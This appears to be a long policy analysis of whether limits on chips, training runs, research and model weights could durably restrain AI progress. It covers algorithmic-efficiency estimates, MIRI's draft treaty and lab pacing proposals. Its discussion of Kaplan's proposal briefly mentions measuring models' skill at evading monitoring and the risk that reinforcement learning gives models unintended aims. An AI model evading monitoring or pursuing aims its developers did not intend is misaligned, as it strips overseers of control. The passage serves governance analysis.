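Smaller models could return sooner. The Titan supercomputer used 28 nm GPUs that each did about 4 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, about 170,000 of them, nine times as many as Titan had, could repeat the K2 flagship's main training run in 90 days. This estimate is optimistic for Titan's GPUs, which had little memory and slow connections, but engineers could design a better 28 nm chip for AI. The 10²⁷ FLOP run would need about 80 million Titan GPUs to finish in the same time, so 28 nm chips could bring back a model like K2 but probably not today's frontier models.

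### After a twenty-year break

If the chips, code, data and papers survived but everyone who had trained a large model spent twenty years doing something else, somebody would have to maintain the machines. Many of the engineers would still be of working age, because the field is young, but they would be out of practice. This leaves aside, for now, any help from AI agents.

No AI team has come back from such a long break, so the best evidence comes from people catching up with published work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, and the others used or adapted existing ideas. METR found that, over the whole period,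 directly imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3 times and new inventions 1.6 times.

Newcomers can therefore recover a lot by reading and experimenting. But these volunteers worked on a tiny model, and many of the ideas they borrowed came from researchers who were active at the time. After a long break, there would be nobody to ask, and nobody would be familiar with the faults that appear only on very large clusters.

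Teaching material would help with the early steps. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contains a course exercise in which students train a small chatbot with *nanochat*.

DeepSeek and xAI each took about a year and a half to produce a leading model while many others were working in the field. Two to five years seems a fair guess for a team starting after the break. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. Three years at those rates would cost about $420 million to $650 million. In a 2024 study of earlier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs. Adding staff costs in that proportion brings the total to about $600 million to $1.3 billion.

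### When the public sites go dark

If GitHub, Hugging Face and the main package indexes vanished overnight, most large AI companies could carry on with their own copies. Everybody else would turn to mirrors, archives and colleagues' laptops. The whole Software Heritage archive is about two petabytes, so a new host with a connection of 10 billion bits per second could copy it in

2 × 10¹⁵ × 8 / 10¹⁰ = 1.6 million seconds

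or about 19 days. PyTorch and the other essential programs are a tiny part of that, and a new host could have them running within hours. Popular models would reappear nearly as quickly, though many obscure ones would be gone for good.

Code would take longer to replace if the private copies disappeared too. Using AI agents to move Bun to another language would have cost about 31 cents a line at public prices. At that rate, 2 million lines of training software (a guess at the minimum needed) would cost about $600,000. Writing the software from published descriptions, with no working original to compare it with, might cost ten times as much. That would still be trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

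### The smallest set that could regrow the rest

The table assumes that only one layer is lost at a time. Losing several at once is worse because some layers must be rebuilt before others. For instance, engineers need chips to practise on, and nobody can train new weights until every other layer is in place.

The published ideas alone seem enough to rebuild the other layers within a few decades, provided the ordinary world around AI survives, including universities, libraries, websites and the fabs that make 28 nm chips. Programmers could write the code from the papers, companies could collect new text, and chipmakers could work their way back to better chips. Skilled people could be the starting layer instead, since they could write down the main ideas from memory.

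Even if every layer were lost, people could in principle rebuild them all. Researchers invented all of this once, and their successors would at least know that it was possible. But starting from nothing could take a very long time. About sixty years passed between the first trainable neural networks and the transformer, partly because computers were too slow.

People could work on code, data and chips at the same time, so a rough estimate for regrowth from published ideas alone is

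time ≈ (longest of code, data and chips) + people + training

Code and data might each take a year, chips 6 to 12 years, relearning 2 to 5 years and the training itself about four months. That makes roughly 8 to 17 years. The total could be lower, because engineers could practise on older chips while waiting for new ones. If today's chips and fabs had also survived, it would be only about 3 to 6 years, so losing chips and the industry that makes them causes the longest delay. That delay would be longer still if the older fabs were gone too.

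### What if a capable model survives?

The six layers are less separate than this estimate suggests, because a good model already contains the published ideas and can write code, generate training text and advise engineers. If one drive containing Kimi K3 survived, along with a machine to run it, people might recover much faster.

There is good evidence that models can do much of this work. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system whose AI agents handled the later stages of training from start to finish, using public data, for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. An inexperienced team would struggle to notice this kind of fault.

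A public model is less useful than the best closed one, but still useful. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tests how well agents improve a small training program. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent of the measured gap, while Kimi K3, a public model, closed 52.2 per cent.

The agents also have limits. *Athanor* found that, once the agents could run experiments easily, the main obstacle was the lack of variety in their ideas. In July, METR (2026) compared how much progress agents and people make for the same amount of money. On the task it tested, agents were better value only for budgets up to somewhere between zero and $3,000. Newer models have probably raised that limit.

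AI agents need chips to do research. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small model. They beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60, but only after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Without those chips, the agents could have suggested the same changes but not found out which ones worked.

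Generating data has the same problem. A large ordinary server might produce seven tokens a second from a model like Ergo, or about 220 million a year. That is plenty for advice, but producing the K2 Team's 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text would take about 45,000 such servers a year. Fewer would be needed if each server handled many requests at once, but more if the servers were built from slower 28 nm chips.

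A surviving model would help most if the chips had also survived. It might cut the 3 to 6 years of rebuilding to 1 or 2. If the chips were gone, it would probably save a few of the 8 to 17 years by writing the software and helping engineers interpret their results. Both figures are guesses. The engineers would still have to build the machines, wait weeks or months for each batch of test wafers, and find out what had gone wrong.

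## How fast do better methods weaken a limit on chips?

Developers can train a better model on the same chips each year, because they keep improving their methods and data. A limit that counts only chips therefore gets weaker over time. Researchers describe the combined effect of more chips and better methods as effective computing:

effective computing = physical computing × algorithmic efficiency

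Physical computing is the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which a method reduces the computing needed to reach a given ability, compared with an older method. If this year's method is four times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP now reaches the ability that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year.

### The threefold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which showed how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection that is mostly news. They then fitted a version of the scaling law in which a model's N weights and D tokens count for more each year:

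N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. Training takes about 6ND operations, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b. In the best fit, the computing needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a yearly factor of

2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

or roughly three. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

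The true uncertainty is larger. Newer models tended to be both bigger and better designed, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The method also assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and Anson Ho later acknowledged the criticism. The data also can't be used to distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

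### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates are at least as high. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimated about sixfold from its index of general ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, but that fall partly reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes that paper's estimate for better methods alone as about threefold a year.

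*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. For each level of ability, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the computing needed to reach it, and measured how quickly that low fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. Scher expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

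In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave Ho's updated guess that methods become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. Ho was suspicious of such numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the newer methods would be about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are not very different.

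Distillation may explain part of the gap. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training computing. That figure excludes the computing used to train the teacher. Such gains let followers catch up with little computing, but only if somebody has already trained a larger model.

Better data may explain more of the progress than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to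 learn from mediocre text too. They also tested only the main training stage, so their results leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced many recent gains.

### How much of the gain depends on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with older methods to measure how much training compute each improvement saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all the improvements they tested together reduced it by less than a factor of ten at small scale.

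The transformer was different, because its advantage grew with the amount of computing. Compared with the LSTM, the leading earlier design, it needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. The total gain since 2012 was then about

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

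The gain was 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from DeepMind's revised scaling law, and 2.6-fold from all the other improvements counted. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

On this account, much of the measured progress came from using two ideas at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, even though they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If a limit stopped training runs from growing, this kind of progress would stop too.

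The evidence for the figure of 352 is weak. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure depends on the trend holding over about five more powers of ten, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But there is good evidence that some methods help large runs more than small ones, and Ho and colleagues had already warned that their average might not apply to very small models.

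### What these rates would do to a limit

If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, the time for it to fall by a factor F is

t = ln F / ln r

If better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). A fixed limit on the size of training runs, set today, would by then allow models that now need 100 times as much computing as the limit permits.

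Small clusters would also become more useful. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers, supply this much in a year at 40 per cent of their top speed:

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

The table shows how long today's 10²⁶ FLOP run would take to shrink to a given size. The last column assumes that 9 per cent of the world's chips fail each year, near the top of the range that the operating records support.

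| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year | Yearly change in the world's effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 48 | 65 | About none |
| 1.3-fold | 18 | 24 | Up 18% |
| 2.1-fold | 6.2 | 8.4 | Up 91% |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.7 | Up 173% |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 | Up 810% |

The first row matters most for a restraint that relies on chips wearing out. If 9 per cent of the stock fails each year, the remaining 91 per cent can do the same work once methods are 1/0.91 ≈ 1.10 times as efficient. A gain of 10 per cent a year would therefore cancel the loss, and nearly every estimate is far higher than that. Even at the very pessimistic failure rate of about 26 per cent a year, a gain of 35 per cent would be enough.

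Methods can't keep improving threefold a year for decades. Twenty years at that rate would reduce 10²⁶ FLOP to about 3 × 10¹⁶, which one H100 could do in little more than a minute. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that is enough to train a model with a billion weights on only about 5 million tokens, or the text of some 40 novels. This is too little text to teach a model everything a frontier model knows. The trend must therefore slow, but researchers don't know at what point, and yearly gains could stay above 10 per cent for a long time.

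### How soon frontier ability reaches a gaming card

Frontier abilities have reached home computers quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* compares the best models overall with the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. In the latest measurement, from August 2025, the open models lagged by about seven months on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card then priced under $2,500. The lag ranged from six to twelve months across different tests. As with larger open models, the lag in practical use may be longer than the lag on these tests.

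This lag applies to running models, and training them takes much more computing power. Olmo 3, whose 32 billion weights can be compressed to fit on such a card, would have taken a single H100 about 157 years to train. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, one H100 could do the job in a year after 4.6 years of progress. Developers also often train small models on text generated by much larger ones. The seven-month lag therefore depends on other people's data centres and is poor evidence of what someone with one card could achieve under a limit.

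### Would the gains continue under a limit?

Researchers found today's methods while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, and some think limiting chips would also slow the discovery of new methods.

Their main reason is that a small experiment can be misleading. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that is twice as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who could test it only at the small scale might not develop it. The opposite mistake is common in practice. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further with a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in how long a task AI can complete.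 But that result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed such a slowdown.

The history of the transformer gives some support to the opposing view, that better methods could weaken a limit on chips quickly. Its inventors estimated that training the larger of their two main models in 2017 took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could now supply in about an hour. They ran many other experiments, but a limit that left researchers a few servers would not have prevented the discovery. They also didn't need a huge run to see that the transformer was useful. Estimates of its advantage vary widely, but Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for runs of 2017 size. A gain that large could offset several years of chip losses at once.

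Small-scale work also produces steadier gains. By METR's count, new inventions in the NanoGPT speedrun made training on only eight H100s about 1.3 times faster each year. That alone would more than offset a 9 per cent loss of chips, if the inventions also worked on larger models.

AI agents might make up for some of the missing experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also had to leave out most of its best evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

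Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Tadepalli used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

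The formula suggests what a limit might do. Suppose methods now improve threefold a year, and apply the formula to the logarithm of that gain:

| Change in research inputs | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| None | 200% |
| Computing cut to a tenth | 48% |
| Computing cut to a hundredth | 15% |
| Computing cut to a thousandth | 5% |
| Computing and labour both cut to a hundredth | 1% |

AI agents that did 6.6 times as much useful research as today's workforce would offset the tenfold cut in computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and computing about equal weight, and infers that Anthropic's researchers may already be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. But the agents also run on chips, so a strict limit would reduce both labour and computing.

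The table is only a rough guide. The exponents are guesses based on a period of abundant chips, and may not hold after a hundredfold cut. The formula also leaves out the tendency for ideas to get harder to find, which would slow progress, and sudden jumps, which would speed it up. A limit on chips would probably slow discovery a lot, but as long as many people were still free to do the research, gains of 10 per cent a year would not be hard to reach for at least the first decade.

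### What evidence would decide it

Ho suggested studying what happens to software progress when researchers are short of computing power. A laboratory could do this by giving similar teams all, one-tenth or one-hundredth of the usual computing power for six months, then testing each team's best methods in large training runs of the same size. If the team with the least computing power made nearly as much progress as the others, limiting chips would do little to slow the discovery of better methods.

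Laboratories could also check their old records to see how often methods that worked in small tests still worked at full size. Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' comparison at 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP would show whether the transformer's advantage keeps growing, and similar tests of newer methods would show how common that pattern is.

China's experience is only partial evidence of how fast better methods would weaken a worldwide limit on chips. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with fewer chips, but they could learn from laboratories with far more computing power, which would not exist under such a limit.

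## Where would lasting restraint have to act?

Governments that limited only chips would have to keep tightening the limit, because training methods keep improving. So a restraint meant to last decades would have to control research too, or make chips so scarce that better methods could not make up for the shortage. Few of the measures that companies and governments proposed in late 2026 are designed to do either.

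### Removing a capability or policing it

A delay succeeds if people use the time to finish a particular job, such as replacing weak encryption. A lasting restraint has no end date, so it has to survive changes of government, economic crises and the retirement of everyone who set it up.

Governments could remove a capability, for instance by scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, or they could leave the chips in place and police their use. Removal costs far more at the start, but anyone who wanted to cheat would first have to rebuild. Starting from older factories, it might take 6 to 12 years to make useful AI chips again, and the work would be hard to hide. If the chips still exist, a government that expels the inspectors can start training at once. Half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about five weeks.

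Policing also has to work every year. If p is the chance that the controls break down in any one year, the chance that they last T years is

(1 − p)^T

If the yearly risk of failure is 1 per cent, the controls have a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If it is 3 per cent, the chance falls to 22 per cent. Governments would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.2 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance. These figures assume that the risk stays the same, but real controls might get stronger as people got used to them, or weaker as people forgot what they were for.

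Removing chip factories also requires watching for new ones afterwards. But an inspector who misses the first year of an eight-year building project has several more years to notice it.

### Bostrom's conjecture

Some people think that any restraint short of stopping science will eventually fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this idea precisely in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless people effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide.

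Bostrom noted two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. Or people might carry on with science in general but never develop one particular technology, which is the outcome a lasting restraint on AI aims for. The conjecture therefore assumes that somebody will always be free to try, and that no institution can block one line of research forever while the rest of science continues.

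At least one technology, human cloning, appears to be an exception so far. Researchers cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, but nobody seems to have cloned a human. Hardly anyone has much to gain from a cloned baby, though, while AI offers money and military power, so this is weak evidence that a restraint on AI would hold.

The conjecture also includes no timescale, so even if it is true, a restraint could last a century before it failed. It is more useful as a warning about substitutes, because it concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. Governments could remove every AI chip and still fail if someone found a way to get the same capabilities from ordinary computers.

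### A treaty based on counting chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that could stay in force for decades. MIRI, an American research group, expects superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

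The United States and China would start the agreement and persuade other countries to join. Each would have a veto over the technical body that ran the inspections. The basic limits apply to the size of a training run:

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
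| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The ban starts at 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. The K2 Team's flagship, whose main training run used about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They therefore based their ban on training computation instead. They set the threshold slightly below the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave some room for better methods.

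Their second limit applies to chips. Any connected group with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own enough to break the rule. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, they do

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could easily reach the lower threshold but would find the upper one impractical. The limit on further training is weaker, since the same cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

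The memory limit would affect people who only want to run a model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, but Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. Running it at full speed would require a monitored facility, although smaller public models would still fit on private machines.

Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and bring them into these facilities. Inspectors would check the chips with cameras, power measurements and visits. They could also require slow cables between the chips, because current training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model does. Operators would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

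Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is well below the size they expect governments to detect easily.

Under the agreement, which does not rely on chips wearing out, factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked each one from the production line to a registered site. The two leading governments could limit yearly production to roughly the number needed for replacements and approved uses.

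### Banning research

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, for three reasons. The computing needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year, so limits on computing would have to fall just as fast. A single invention could add about two years of progress at once, as the transformer did by one estimate, and give little warning. And a completely different kind of AI might need far fewer chips.

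The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal if it did not improve general abilities.

To enforce a ban on research, governments would have to know who could do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could. The leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical. About 70,000 people attended the top AI conferences, and millions more knew the basics. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their jobs and protect whistleblowers. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, they did this for former Soviet weapons scientists by supporting civilian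 projects through the International Science and Technology Center.

New experts would keep appearing, so counting today's experts is a reasonable start but not enough. DeepSeek hired mainly recent graduates, and people can now learn much of the work from public guides and AI agents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed.

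If the ban lasted several decades and nobody trained successors, much of the experts' tacit skill would disappear, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected for bomb design. That would make cheating harder. But inspectors would need some of the same skill to recognise a suspicious training run, so governments would have to keep a small group in practice.

### Why the treaty keeps existing chips

Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips. They accept that if an agreement shut down both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other countries would have plenty of time to intervene.

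They kept the chips mainly so that people could continue to use existing AI and countries that wanted chips would have a reason to join. They also thought inspections would be good enough to make up for the shorter warning. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and other members could use sanctions or, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks against a project to build superintelligence. But a government that planned to cheat might not give notice.

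This choice was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. They warned that if models with that ability appeared, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. AI agents now do a substantial amount of research at the leading companies, and good open-weight models are already publicly available. Network traffic can help an inspector tell training from ordinary use, but not a request for help with accounting software from a request for a better training method.

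So the treaty would now need much more intrusive inspections or fewer chips. Scrapping the chips would avoid having to read people's requests, but it would also take away the useful models that make the treaty easier to accept.

Recent disclosures also show how easily regulators can set a computing threshold too high. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it may miss some of them, depending on how the company counts the later stages of training.

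McCandlish's statement also affects the estimates of how long today's chips would last, which assumed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If a tenth of that is enough, the shrinking stock of chips could support such runs for about 8 more years at the high failure rate, or 26 at the low one.

### Limits based on what models can do

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, define "pacing" as influencing when AI above a given level of ability appears in a country or the world. They suggest that America could start alone. Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

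In November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the statement referred to a measure that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier.

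Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss after the main stage of training:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing, so lower is better. One advantage of limiting perplexity rather than chips or FLOP is that a model still gets closer to the limit when a better method lowers its perplexity without using more chips.

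It is hard to know how soon developers would reach such a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for its models' loss on the company's own program code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, developers would have taken four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the current loss, but at the new rate they would take less than eight months.

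Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit:

- It misses reinforcement learning, which comes after the main stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.
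- Developers can cheat. They could change the training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the finished model any weaker.
- It would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give a model aims its developers did not intend.

Kaplan suggested also measuring a finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would catch more of what matters, but developers would learn most of the results only after training the model. A government that relied on these results would then have to keep the finished weights from being used or stolen.

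OpenAI's principles also do not specify who would set the numbers. Kaplan says that under Pachocki's plan each laboratory would adopt the limits individually, so a company could presumably change its own. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's statement, Downes (2026) dismissed the principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the general idea, but fair criticism of a limit that has no number and no one to enforce it.

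### How much time the company measures gain

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had, on its own, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

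Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

Forecasters have estimated what these measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's latest model but measures the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, in which outside auditors would check how companies use their chips and enforce a 15 per cent cap on the share used to make models more capable.

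| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI automates AI research, 4 weeks until it automates nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months until AI automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until it automates nearly all office work | Lifland |
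| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The agreement between these figures is weak evidence that they are right, because they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. But there is a plausible reason for the delays to be short. Researchers can keep experimenting during a training delay, and during a waiting period they can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A six-week delay can therefore take away a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still make little difference to when the world gets more dangerous AI.

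Larsen and Dean do not think a year would be enough, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the two countries would probably have to cooperate. Amodei, however, calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable".

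The British government is seeking a looser kind of international cooperation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The Compact could help governments notice danger and learn to trust each other's reports, which a stricter agreement would need. But it would not keep any layer scarce, because it would not limit chips, training or research.

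### Acting on weights, secrets or people

A ban on publishing the weights of strong models could work only for unpublished models, since developers can't recall weights they have already released. China would have to take part, because its companies publish the best open-weight models. A single release, leak or theft of a model's weights would permanently defeat the ban for that model, so laboratories worldwide would also need much better security than they have now.

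Secrecy has a similar weakness. A government could classify new training methods, as American law does with nuclear weapon designs, but a method would stay secret only if every other group that found it also kept quiet. Classification might delay its spread by months or years, and the government would have to vet and monitor the researchers for as long as the secret mattered.

Some campaigners appeal directly to researchers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading laboratories. If only a few hundred people are critical to the work, a large group leaving together could set a company back. The July statement had 1,386 signatories, equivalent to more than a quarter of the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues counted in 2025, though the companies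 have since grown and not every signatory is technical.

But Google released Gemini 4 after losing many senior researchers, and companies can hire replacements or give more work to AI agents. The people most likely to leave in response to Bengio's appeal are also those most likely to object to a dangerous decision or report it. Losing them could make a company less careful while slowing it only slightly.

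The main measures differ in what they need from year to year, and in how they would probably break down:

| Measure | Layer | Upkeep | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chips and training runs | Chips | Permanent inspections and lower limits as methods improve | A country expels inspectors, or small hidden clusters become powerful enough |
| Scrapping AI chips and leading factories | Chips | Watching for new factories | A country rebuilds, or ordinary chips become good enough |
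| Export controls | Chips | New rules as buyers and smugglers adapt | Smuggling, rented chips and domestic substitutes |
| Cap on chips used for research | Chips | Regular audits | False reports, or better use of the permitted share |
| Research ban | Ideas and people | Interviews, audits and prosecutions | A small group works unnoticed |
| Secrecy | Ideas | Security clearances and monitoring | A leak or an independent discovery |
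| Limit on loss or ability | Weights | Trusted tests and secure storage of strong models | Companies manipulate the tests or move the limit |
| Waiting period | Weights | Checks on how companies use new models | Research continues with the previous model |
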